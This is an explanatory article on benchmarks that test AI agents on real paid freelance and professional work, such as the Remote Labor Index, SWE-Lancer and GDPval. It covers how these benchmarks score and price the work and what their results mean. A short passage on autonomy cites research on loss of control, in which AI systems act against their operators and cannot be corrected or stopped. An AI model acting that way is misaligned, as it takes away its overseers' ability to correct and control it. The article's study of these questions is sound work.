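# Real freelance projects, earnings and accepted work as measures of AI agent autonomy

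## What does it mean to test an AI agent on a real paid project?

In a benchmark of real paid work, researchers give an AI system complete pieces of work of the kind people do for a living and check whether the results meet the standard a client would expect. A benchmark has a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of scoring them, so people can compare systems. The main benchmarks of paid work date from 2025. Economists and policymakers look to them for signs of how much computer-based work AI could take over, and AI safety researchers use them as one gauge of how far a system gets without help.

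### One commission, from brief to finished files

A client with a new earbud design wanted five short 3D animations for marketing. The clips had to show the silicone tips, the charging case, the left and right markings, and a swappable stem that lets the wearer replace the battery. The client supplied five still images, which showed the earbuds from the back, front and top, the battery swap, and the case. The deliverables were five video files and 3D models of the earbuds and case. The job took a reported 60 hours of human work, according to Brand and Burnham (2026) in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI.

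That commission is now one of 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Ten of the projects, including this one, are public, and the rest are private so that AI developers cannot train their models on them. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (*Remote Labor Index*, 2025) built the collection mostly by buying old work samples from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work. Each project has a brief, which is the client's written instructions, usually some input files (here the five pictures), and a deliverable, which is the finished file or files that the professional handed over. An AI system gets the brief and the input files and has to produce its own deliverable. The judges keep the professional's version, called the reference deliverable, as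 the standard that the AI's work has to meet.

These briefs are probably tidier than the messages clients really send, since they come with everything the job requires and very little else. The research team went back to freelancers for missing material, replaced company names and logos with invented ones, and arranged every brief under the same three headings: the work, the material provided, and the deliverables.

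A language model by itself only turns an input into an output. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or desktop software, and each step builds on the result of the last. On the earbuds job, an agent might write a script that builds the shape in a 3D program, take a screenshot, find the stem too thick, correct the script, and continue until it has five clips to save.

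The scaffold is the software around the model that makes this possible. It gives the model its tools and instructions and sets the time limit and budget. Scores depend a good deal on the scaffold. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, agents had about an hour and at most $30 of computing per project. By 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an agent had a full Linux desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for one expensive model. A second agent now criticises each draft as a demanding client would, and the first one revises it. Some gaps are hard to close because, as Brand and Burnham point out, Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 do not run on Linux, so agents use less capable substitutes. Elicitation is researchers' term for the effort to draw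 out a model's best performance. A low score can come from a weak model or from weak elicitation, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone.

### Exams and commissions

Most AI benchmarks use a program to score the work, either by checking answers against known ones or by running tests on code. The tasks behind METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are scored this way. METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do alone, mostly uses self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It warns that most jobs are messier than its tasks because they involve other people and no algorithm can score the result.

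No algorithm decides whether five earbud clips are good enough for a marketing campaign, either. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists in their early trials and found that a deliverable could satisfy the checklist and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design work. They therefore use human evaluators, who compare the agent's files with the reference deliverable and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them as the commissioned work. If the human professional's version has a small flaw, a similar flaw does not fail the agent's. Three evaluators can judge a project, and the majority decides. They judge the project as a whole, so an agent that produces four good clips out of five gets no partial credit. The paper's examples of failure include an attempt at the earbud project by OpenAI's GPT-5.

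The same model can score far higher on an exam than on paid projects. On the leaderboards of Scale Labs, Scale AI's evaluation group, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 solves 99.1 percent of SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of programming problems taken from open-source projects and graded by automatic tests, but it scores 17.9 percent on the Remote Labor Index. Different grading explains only part of the gap, because SWE-Bench Pro is all code and the Remote Labor Index leans towards 3D models, video, drawings and sound.

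Four tests supply most of the evidence on agents and paid work. SWE-Lancer, which OpenAI published in February 2025, consists of freelance software jobs that clients had already paid for, and its score is the total price of the jobs a model completes. *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also from OpenAI, uses assignments that professionals in 44 occupations based on their own work. Experts rank unlabelled deliverables, and the win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the AI's deliverable ranks above or level with the professional's. The Remote Labor Index, from October 2025, reports an automation rate, the share of whole freelance projects on which evaluators find the AI's deliverable at least as good as the professional's and acceptable to a reasonable client. *UpBench* (November 2025), by Yi, Liu and colleagues at Upwork, uses 322 simple jobs from the company's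 marketplace and reports a completion rate, the share of jobs on which a deliverable meets every critical and important requirement on an expert's checklist.

### What autonomy covers here

When Scale AI launched the Remote Labor Index, it described the aim as finding out whether an AI can be the freelancer, rather than a helpful assistant on parts of a project. Autonomy in these tests therefore means getting from the brief to the deliverable without human help. The prompts for the first round included the sentence "Do not ask any questions." But the earbuds brief doesn't specify the length of the clips or the setting in which the product should appear, and many human freelancers would want to check both before spending 60 hours on the project. Brand and Burnham see this as a limit on how realistic such benchmarks are, because the agent works from one fixed prompt and hands in one set of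 files, whereas people at work go back and forth to settle what they want.

A working freelancer also has to choose a goal, find a client, agree on scope and price, and keep the business going for months. In a benchmark, the researchers settle all of that in advance, provide the computer and pay the bills. To get projects they could standardise, Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needs contact with the client (such as tutoring), team projects, open-ended contracts, and jobs such as search-engine optimisation, whose results take time to show. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues also exclude tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge, and they acknowledge that in real life it often takes effort just to work out what the task is. UpBench includes only fixed-price jobs with a single milestone. Other benchmarks test some of the missing abilities.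 For example, HiL-Bench, run by Scale Labs, tests whether agents recognise gaps in their information and ask useful questions about them.

The 60 hours spent on the earbuds were a person's working time, and an agent attempting the job now has at most 24 hours. METR makes a similar distinction about its time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50 percent. A two-hour time horizon describes how hard a task the model can manage, not how long it can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they get right, so completing a project that took someone a week and a half is no evidence that an agent could work for that long.

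Autonomy also matters to people who study loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) ties that risk to growing autonomy, and *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) gives as a reason that people cannot reliably control a system whose actions they cannot predict. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says researchers should assess propensities (what a model tends to do) as well as capabilities.

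### Acceptance, price and earnings

In the same launch post, Scale AI wrote that the freelancers behind the Remote Labor Index had earned a combined $143,991, and that the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, had "earned $1,720". Nobody paid Manus, but it had produced acceptable work on six of the 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5 percent. The best score on the Scale Labs leaderboard has since risen to 21.25 percent, for Anthropic's Opus 5.5, but the dollar figures for agents still aren't actual payments.

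The automation rate counts every project equally, regardless of price. "Dollars earned" is the total price of the projects an agent completes to the required standard, where each price is what the human deliverable cost. Manus's $1,720 is 1.2 percent of the total, about half its automation rate, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. The two measures can rank agents differently. In that first round, xAI's Grok 4 got five projects accepted, worth $858 together, while GPT-5 got four, worth $1,180. Project prices vary widely, with a median of $200 and a maximum of $22,500. An agent that completed only the most expensive project would have an automation rate of 0.4 percent but earn nearly 16 percent of the available dollars.

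The professionals reported those prices, giving either what they had earned or what they thought would be a fair price for making the same thing again. So even the human total is partly an estimate.

To earn money in a market, an agent has to do more than produce an acceptable file. Its operator would have to win the job against other bidders and then satisfy the actual client, who may be pickier or more forgiving than the reasonable client the evaluators have in mind. The price might also fall. Mazeika and colleagues put the average cost of generating a deliverable in their first round at $2.34, and a client who knew that might well decline to pay $200. Yi and colleagues are more careful with their wording. They call the sum of past payouts on the jobs an agent completes "earnings potential", a proxy for practical usefulness, and they list among their study's limits that passing a checklist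 is not the same as winning a client's acceptance.

The Remote Labor Index paid human freelancers between $15 and $200 for each old project, with an average of $41.

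## What does a score in dollars measure?

That $41 paid for a copy of an old project. The projects had originally cost $633 on average to make, according to figures that freelancers gave Mazeika and colleagues. The same files can have two very different prices, depending on whether the freelancer is selling a finished work sample or several days of labour. Every score in dollars therefore depends on how the tasks are priced.

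### SWE-Lancer

*Introducing the SWE-Lancer benchmark* (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 1,400 software jobs from Upwork, for which clients had paid a total of $1 million. The jobs range from $50 bug fixes to new features costing $32,000. OpenAI publicly released a subset worth $500,800, called SWE-Lancer Diamond, and most later scores refer to it.

In a coding task, one of the two types of task, the model gets the text of an issue (a report of a bug or a missing feature, with the behaviour the client wants) and a copy of the code from before the issue was fixed. It has to write a patch, a set of changes to that code. The graders apply the patch and run end-to-end tests, in which a program operates the application in a web browser as a user would. For a bug in an expenses app, a test might log in, enter a payment in euros and check that the right total appears.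 According to the *GPT-4.5 System Card*, OpenAI's report on that model's abilities and risks, professional engineers wrote the tests by hand, and each set went through three independent reviews. The model can't see the tests. It is credited with the job's full price if its patch passes all of them, and with nothing otherwise.

In a management task, the model chooses one of several proposals for solving an issue instead of writing code. The proposals come from the original online discussion, and the model gets the price of the task if it picks the same one as the engineering manager the client had hired.

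The dollar totals for the two types of task shouldn't really be added together. A model that guessed among four proposals would be right about a quarter of the time, but it couldn't pass a set of browser tests that way. OpenAI describes a task's price as the payout to the freelancer who completed it. If that applies to management tasks too, a model that picks the right plan gets credit for the whole repair, although choosing a plan is usually much less work than carrying it out.

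At launch in February 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It passed 26.2 percent of the coding tasks and 44.9 percent of the management tasks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. DX's *Can LLMs earn $1M from real freelance coding work?* puts Claude's total at about $403,000 of the possible $1 million, ahead of OpenAI's own GPT-4o and o1.

Most of the money in these early results came from picking proposals. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released the same month, passed 20 percent of the coding tasks in the public set, earning $41,625, and 44 percent of the management tasks, earning $144,500. Management tasks, in which it wrote no code, thus accounted for 78 percent of its total. Two months later, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that a launch version of o4-mini earned $56,375 for coding but no more than $14,250 for management, because it often misjudged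 the cause of a bug and chose a proposal that didn't fully fix it. o4-mini therefore earned about a third more than GPT-4.5 on coding but well under half as much in total.

*SWE-Manager* (2026), a paper on choosing between proposals before any coding starts, avoids this problem by separating the two types of task. For each type, it reports the number and percentage of tasks passed, the dollars earned, and the percentage of the available money earned. Readers need all of these, because a dollar figure is hard to interpret without its maximum. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) credits GPT-5 with $112,000 on the coding tasks, o3 with $86,000, and GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, with $9,000, but gives no maximum. The $500,800 can't serve as the maximum because it includes the management tasks. Readers can therefore rank the models but can't tell how much of the work was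 left undone.

Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. In July 2025 OpenAI changed the dataset so that tasks no longer need an internet connection while they run, because that need had been a main source of variation between runs. In the August list o4-mini has $66,000 for coding, about $10,000 more than in April. The April figure came from a version without web browsing, on the older dataset. OpenAI also makes only one attempt per task and warns that results can vary a lot from run to run. It is hard to say which of these accounts for the increase.

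OpenAI then switched to percentages. GPT-5.1-Codex, a version of GPT-5.1 for programming, scored 66.3 percent on the coding tasks, and its successor GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 79.9 percent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours*. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* reported 81.4 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex, 76.0 for GPT-5.2-Codex and 74.6 for GPT-5.2. These are probably percentages of tasks passed, not of dollars earned, since OpenAI's system cards report pass rates, but the announcement doesn't specify.

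The best published score on the coding tasks rose from 26.2 to 81.4 percent in a year. Some of that rise may come from the new dataset and better scaffolds, and some from training on the public tasks, which have been online since launch. But the rise is too large for those changes to explain all of it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* and the later announcements cover the coding tasks but not the management tasks.

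### Dollars earned on the Remote Labor Index

The first round of the Remote Labor Index shows how much weighting by price can change the results. In this table, the number of accepted projects is the automation rate multiplied by the total of 240 projects, and the last column is the dollar amount divided by that number.

| Agent | Projects accepted | Automation rate | Dollars earned | Share of $143,991 | Average per accepted project |
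|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | $1,720 | 1.2% | $287 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 2.1% | $1,280 | 0.9% | $256 |
| GPT-5, command line | 4 | 1.7% | $1,180 | 0.8% | $295 |
| Grok 4 | 5 | 2.1% | $858 | 0.6% | $172 |
| GPT-5, desktop | 2 | 0.8% | $858 | 0.6% | $429 |
| ChatGPT agent | 3 | 1.3% | $520 | 0.4% | $173 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 0.8% | $210 | 0.1% | $105 |

Grok 4 and Sonnet 4.5 each completed five projects, but Sonnet's were worth 50% more in total. GPT-5 appears twice because Mazeika and colleagues tested it with two scaffolds, one in which it typed commands and one in which it operated a desktop with mouse and keyboard. With the desktop scaffold it completed only two projects, but they were worth exactly as much as Grok 4's five.

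I would not read much into the order of the dollar column, and neither should anyone choosing an agent.

Manus and Sonnet 4.5 are $440 apart, less than the average project's price, so one more accepted project could reverse their ranking. About a dozen projects have no recorded price, so completing one raises an agent's automation rate but not its earnings.

Every average in the last column is below the overall average of $633, but that isn't enough yet to conclude that agents can complete only low-priced projects. A few expensive projects pull the overall average far above the $200 median, so five projects drawn at random would usually average less than $633 too. Most of the averages in the table are close to the median or above it.

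### Autoflation

The second money measure, autoflation, is the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of getting all the projects done. Mazeika and colleagues compare it to a price index, which tracks what a fixed basket of goods costs over time. Here the basket is the set of projects, and for each one the buyer takes the cheapest method that gives an acceptable result, whether a person or any of the agents tested:

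Autoflation = 1 − Σ min(H, A) ÷ Σ H

H is the human price of a project, A is the lowest cost at which any agent completed it, and Σ means the sum over all projects. If every agent failed the project, A is infinite, so the buyer pays the human price.

In an invented example, a buyer needs a logo, a brochure and an animation, which people would make for $40, $400 and $1,560, or $2,000 in all. One agent produces an acceptable logo but uses $60 of computing. Another completes the brochure for $10. No agent completes the animation. The buyer pays a person $40 for the logo, because the agent costs more, $10 for the agent's brochure and $1,560 for a person to make the animation. The total is $1,610, so autoflation is 1 − 1,610 ÷ 2,000, or 19.5 percent.

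The same results score differently on the other measures. Both agents have an automation rate of one in three. The first has earned $40, even though its logo saved the buyer nothing, and the second has earned $400. If a third agent then completed the animation for $50, the total bill would fall to $100 and autoflation would rise to 95 percent. One expensive project can therefore determine autoflation, as it can dollars earned.

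Autoflation describes all the agents together and can only rise as researchers add new ones, so an evaluator who wrongly accepted an expensive project could distort it permanently. Mazeika and colleagues therefore rechecked every AI deliverable that evaluators had marked as successful. They describe first-round autoflation as close to the lowest possible value. Based on the table, it was at most 4.6 percent, or $6,626 in savings, which assumes that no two agents completed the same project and that their computing was free.

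The formula also leaves out the cost of failed attempts, as if the buyer knew in advance which projects an agent could do. At the first round's average of $2.34 per attempt, trying all 240 projects would cost about $560, more than ChatGPT agent or Gemini 2.5 Pro was credited with earning. The omission matters more now that an agent may spend up to $50 on a project. An agent that spent the full amount every time would cost $12,000, over 8 percent of the value of the index.

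### Where the prices come from

SWE-Lancer and UpBench use the amounts clients paid. Yi and colleagues work at Upwork, so they can link each job to a verified payout. They left out hourly jobs because the scope and the quality of the result are harder to determine.

The Remote Labor Index's prices, a mix of reported fees and estimates, are less exact. Freelancers often rounded, and when one gave a range, Mazeika and colleagues took the midpoint. Most of the projects with a known date were less than about five years old, and the researchers didn't adjust for inflation, so they think the prices probably understate what the work would cost today.

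GDPval has no payment data because professionals prepared its assignments for the benchmark. Instead, GDPval estimates an assignment's value by multiplying the hours the work takes by the median hourly wage in the occupation. A seven-hour assignment in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour is valued at $280, whoever the client is. This makes the values consistent, but they are hours of work converted into dollars and don't show what anyone would pay for the result.

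### What a price stands for

A job's price partly reflects how much work it takes. In the Remote Labor Index, price and working time have a correlation of 0.785 when both are on logarithmic scales, so differences in working time account for roughly 60 percent of the variation in price on that scale. The true correlation may be weaker, because the same freelancers reported both figures, often from memory, and some may have calculated their hours from the fee and their usual rate.

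Wages also affect a score in dollars. The freelancers who supplied the Remote Labor Index had earned an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. The experts Yi and colleagues hired for UpBench had also earned a little over $10 an hour. Projects in the Remote Labor Index averaged $633 and 28.9 hours, or about $22 an hour. A project of that length would be worth $289 at $10 an hour, about $633 at $22, and $1,156 at an illustrative American professional wage of $40. The same agent, handing in the same acceptable files, would earn four times as much at $40 an hour as at $10.

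A client's budget and deadline also affect prices. A large company may pay more than a sole trader for the same logo, and a client who needs it by tomorrow will often pay extra. Some job posts in UpBench set hard deadlines. A rush fee compensates a person for giving up an evening, but it doesn't mean the job would be hard for an agent that can finish it in an hour.

In SWE-Lancer, price did not track difficulty for AI. A main author of METR's time-horizon study wrote in January 2026 that, as OpenAI had observed, the value of a SWE-Lancer task doesn't correlate with a model's success rate. The author had expected price to be a decent stand-in for engineers' hours, and added, "I still don't know why this is."

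One possible explanation is that clients set prices by habit or budget, so a $1,000 job is often no harder than a $500 one. Another is that price does follow human effort, but the things that make a job slow for a person, such as finding the right place in a large codebase, are not the things that make a model fail. The missing correlation is more surprising because the tests are all-or-nothing, which should make big features harder to pass, since a patch has more chances to fail.

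If success has nothing to do with price, a model that passes 30 percent of the tasks will on average earn about 30 percent of the money, and its share of the money will differ from its pass rate only by chance. That difference can be large, because one $32,000 feature counts for as much as 640 bug fixes at $50. The pass rate on the coding tasks is therefore a better measure of what a model can do. Dollars are more useful for estimating how much of a client's spending the completed work represents, provided that the prices are real payouts.

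The same test wasn't possible in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, because the best agent had only six accepted projects. Opus 5.5's rate of 21.25 percent amounts to 51 accepted projects, enough to check whether they are cheaper than the rest.

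## How often does AI match professionals on set assignments?

SWE-Lancer and the Remote Labor Index both start from work that somebody bought. For GDPval, named after gross domestic product (GDP), OpenAI instead chose sectors of the American economy, then occupations within them, and paid professionals to write assignments for those occupations. GDPval therefore covers many kinds of work that rarely appear on a freelance marketplace, such as nursing, police supervision and wholesale purchasing.

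### How OpenAI chose the occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues chose the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024: real estate, government, manufacturing, professional services, health care, finance, retail, wholesale and information. In each sector they looked for the five occupations with the largest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. They ended up with only four in retail, for a total of 44. Workers in these occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

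The team identified computer work using O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o labelled each task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

Jobs that meet that threshold can still involve a lot of hands-on work. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) includes registered nurses, pharmacists, concierges and recreation workers in its full list. GDPval tests only the tasks in these jobs that produce a file, so a high score for nursing means good care plans and similar documents.

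Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, argue that it is a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is spread unevenly across the economy. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks in areas such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Their approach makes sense for tracking the limits of the strongest models, but GDPval's list is better for estimating how much ordinary office work AI could do, since it covers the fields where most of the wages are.

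### How an assignment gets written

In one assignment, an audio technician has to draw the stage plan that a touring band of five musicians sends ahead to each venue. The two lead singers use earpieces but also want their voices in the speakers in front of them, the drummer wants a speaker at about ten o'clock, and the bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, each of which needs its own connection box. The plan has to be a one-page landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom, icons for the equipment, numbered lists of inputs and outputs, and speakers numbered counterclockwise from stage right.

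The people who wrote GDPval's assignments had at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. They had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each writer produced a request, often with reference files attached, and also did the work to create the human deliverable. The median assignment takes a professional four hours, and the longest takes 605 hours.

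OpenAI's models then flagged possible faults in the assignments, such as missing files or work that looked too trivial, and the writers could overrule them. A general reviewer checked each assignment against the project's rules. A reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could complete it with the material provided. Another expert then sent back comments until the assignment was good enough. Each assignment had at least three human reviews, and five on average.

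The full set has 1,320 assignments, 30 for each occupation. OpenAI has released the requests and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and the published scores come from those 220.

### How the experts compare the work

Graders work in the occupation the assignment comes from. A grader for the stage plan would be another audio technician, who gets the request and two or more unlabelled PDFs, ranks them and explains the ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. At launch, every model made three attempts at each of the 220 assignments, and three graders judged each attempt. That comes to 1,980 comparisons and more than 1,980 hours of expert time per model. OpenAI also offers a much cheaper automated judge but doesn't consider it a full substitute for the experts.

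The graders mark each AI deliverable as better than the professional's, as good as it, or worse. The win-or-tie rate includes ties, so 50 percent is a slightly misleading benchmark for equality. If two equally good professionals competed and the graders called a tie a fifth of the time, each would win 40 percent of the comparisons and have a win-or-tie rate of 60 percent. A model with a rate of exactly 50 percent would still be somewhat behind the professionals.

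The public leaderboard reports both a win rate and a win-or-tie rate, and Epoch AI shows the win rate by default. When two GDPval scores for the same model differ widely, the first thing to check is which rate each one uses.

The comparison isn't perfectly blind. The researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style, which sometimes gave the source away. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. Graders who recognised an AI's work could have judged it too harshly or too generously, and the results don't show which happened more often.

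### The launch results

In September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first of seven models, winning or tying 47.6 percent of the time. The first version of the paper described this as just over half of the tasks, but Patwardhan and colleagues corrected it to just under half in their 2026 revision. In the paper's cost analysis, the win rate of OpenAI's own models rose from 12.5 percent for GPT-4o, released in spring 2024, to 39.0 percent for GPT-5, released in summer 2025.

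Claude did especially well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, and led on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. GPT-5 was better on plain text, and OpenAI credited it with greater accuracy. The revised paper gives a more detailed breakdown, made by having a model sort the graders' written explanations into types of failure. The figures are percentages of all of each model's samples.

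| Failure | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | 2.68 | 2.22 | 3.43 | 3.18 |
| Requested file missing | 1.77 | 1.36 | 7.78 | 6.01 |
| Required content missing | 3.79 | 5.40 | 8.23 | 8.23 |
| Required visuals missing | 2.42 | 2.47 | 3.23 | 3.43 |
| Wrong format | 0.56 | 0.81 | 4.19 | 4.90 |
| Unusable files | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.36 | 0.86 |
| Broken formatting | 2.58 | 5.05 | 4.65 | 8.18 |

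GPT-5 made only slightly fewer factual errors than Claude, 44 against 53 in 1,980 comparisons per model. The difference in formatting is larger, with 100 problems for GPT-5 and 51 for Claude. The table's categories cover at most 15 percent of Claude's comparisons, but Claude lost 52 percent, so most of its losses are unexplained. In many of those cases, the grader may simply have thought the professional's version was stronger.

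Win rates were highest on assignments that take a professional less than two hours and fell steadily as assignments got longer. The best models came close to matching the professionals in government, retail and wholesale, but in some other sectors every model did poorly.

Some of GPT-5's failures were easy to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told the model to turn every page into an image and check it before submitting. They also had it produce four versions and had another copy of GPT-5 pick the best. The share of agents that inspected their files as images rose from 15 to 97 percent. Black squares, which had spoiled over half of GPT-5's PDFs, disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent. The win rate rose by five percentage points. In a separate experiment, letting GPT-5 reason for longer raised it by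 up to 6.1 points. The September scores therefore depended partly on how the models were prompted and run, and were probably too low even for the models of the time.

### The 2026 record

Seven months later the scores were far higher. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published on 23 April, reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5, 80.3 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The professional's version beat GPT-5.5's in about 15 percent of comparisons. The 84.9 percent figure doesn't separate GPT-5.5's wins from its ties.

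Small differences in this list mean little. GPT-5.5 Pro costs developers six times as much as GPT-5.5 and is supposed to be more accurate, but it scored lower, at 82.3 percent. The older GPT-5.4 scored 83.0 percent.

Some of the progress since September may be specific to this kind of assignment. By the time OpenAI launched GDPval, it had already shown that it could raise GPT-5's score by training an experimental version of the model. Such training is legitimate, since clients also want well-made spreadsheets, but it means GDPval scores can rise faster than a model's ability to do other kinds of work.

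GPT-5.5's 84.9 percent appears to be the latest official win-or-tie rate. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced the next generation in July, gave results for a different ranking, GDPval-AA, in its table of professional work. OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlighted other tests, including Agents' Last Exam, which covers long professional workflows. In late October the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI had reported no GDPval result for that model.

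OpenAI still uses GDPval, and its study *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2 December 2026) compares gains on the benchmark with growth in business use. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026), departments for which GPT-5.6 improved more on GDPval tended to increase their use of the strongest models faster. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, so differences in GDPval gains account for about 12 percent of the differences in growth. With so few departments, a correlation of that size could easily be chance.

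### GDPval-AA

GDPval-AA is a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It uses OpenAI's assignments but its own scaffold, which gives each model a command line and web browsing. An automated judge compares two models' deliverables without knowing which model made which, and Artificial Analysis calculates each model's Elo rating from many such comparisons.

Elo ratings come from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters, and on the standard scale it translates into an expected share of wins:

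Expected share for A = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) ÷ 400))

Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* in late November 2026 with a rating of 1866, on a scale that fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. The 266-point gap means that the judge should prefer Opus 5.5's work about 82 percent of the time when the two compete. Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) are too close to Opus 5.5 to rank the three reliably, because each rating has a margin of error of about 25 points.

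None of these numbers shows how models compare with professionals, because the professionals' deliverables aren't rated. The ratings could be the same whether every model on the list was worse than a competent professional or every model was better. Artificial Analysis would have to enter the human work as another competitor to find out where people rank.

A gap between two models can also give the wrong impression of how either compares with people. In OpenAI's July table, which used the earlier version 2 of the ranking, GPT-5.5 had 1,494 points and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro had 962, which implies that GPT-5.5 would win more than 95 percent of their comparisons. In April, though, Gemini 3.1 Pro had matched or beaten the professionals on about two thirds of the assignments. The two tests use different graders and scaffolds, so their results may not be consistent, but a model can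 evidently lose to a stronger one almost every time and still match or beat professionals on most assignments.

### How bad the losses were

A deliverable can lose to a professional's because it is slightly less detailed or because it would hurt someone. To find out which was more common, Patwardhan and colleagues took assignments on which GPT-5 had lost and asked other experts from the occupation to rate its work again. The experts had four options:

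- **Catastrophic:** harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis, advice to commit fraud or an insult to a customer.
- **Bad:** unfit for use, but not dangerous or offensive.
- **Acceptable but subpar:** usable, although the professional's version was stronger.
- **Model better:** the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred GPT-5's version.

"Acceptable but subpar" was the most common rating, at a little under half. About 29 percent were bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent that were catastrophic. In 23 percent, the new expert thought GPT-5 had been better after all.

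These are shares of GPT-5's losses, so the shares of all its work are smaller. GPT-5 lost at most 61 percent of its comparisons, so up to 18 percent of its deliverables were unfit for use and just under 2 percent were dangerous. If GPT-5.5's losses had the same mix, about 4 percent of its work would be unfit and about 0.5 percent dangerous. A firm that gave it a thousand assignments a month would then get back four or five dangerous deliverables. This is a rough guess, since the mix may have changed as the models improved.

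The experts rerated only GPT-5's losses, so they would not have caught a serious mistake that a grader overlooked in work the grader preferred.

### Shorter instructions

The stage-plan assignment specifies almost everything, down to the direction in which to number the speakers. In another experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42 percent of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. A shortened prompt for the band's stage plan might ask for one page and leave the layout to the technician.

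Expert graders found that GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mostly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The experiment used an earlier version of the public assignments, so its scores can't be compared with the main results, and it tested only GPT-5. It also doesn't show that people would have done better, because the professional deliverables came from the people who wrote the assignments, who knew what they wanted however little the prompt said. A fairer test would also give the short prompt to a second professional.

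The full prompts may be more natural than they seem. The experts who graded the work also rated the instructions, and they considered 89 percent of the public assignments about as clear and detailed as they would expect in real work. They thought about 8 percent gave too little information and 3 percent too much.

### Assignments written for the test

The assignments in GDPval are realistic, but no client commissioned them or could refuse to pay for bad work. OpenAI says the deliverables are either real pieces of work or similarly constructed ones. The writers had to leave out confidential material, and they replaced any that slipped through with fictional data. Experts who reviewed the assignments gave them an average score of 4.5 out of 5 for how representative they were.

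Besides work that depends on conversation or unwritten knowledge, Patwardhan and colleagues exclude manual and physical work, tasks that need access to personal information, and tasks that need proprietary software. The software exclusion rules out a lot of office work, since many companies run on their own programs. Within the 44 occupations, the public assignments involve 26 of O*NET's 41 general work activities, but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks that the researchers counted.

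The revised paper warns that people could misuse the results to make premature claims about job replacement, and says nobody should use them to justify hiring, firing or pay decisions.

GDPval also gives the model only one attempt at each task. OpenAI says this leaves out cases such as a lawyer revising a legal brief after hearing from the client, or needing to talk to the client before deciding that a brief is the right way to help.

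## How often would a client accept an AI's work on a whole project?

The median GDPval assignment takes a professional four hours. In the Remote Labor Index, the median project took 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 because a few projects were very large, the longest taking 450 hours. A finished project has to include everything the client asked for, and its parts have to fit together.

### What the projects involve

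Mazeika and colleagues classified the 240 projects using Upwork's list of 64 kinds of work, and they fall into 23 of these. The largest groups include video and animation, computer-aided design (CAD), graphic design, game development, audio and architecture. Original music makes up about 6 percent.

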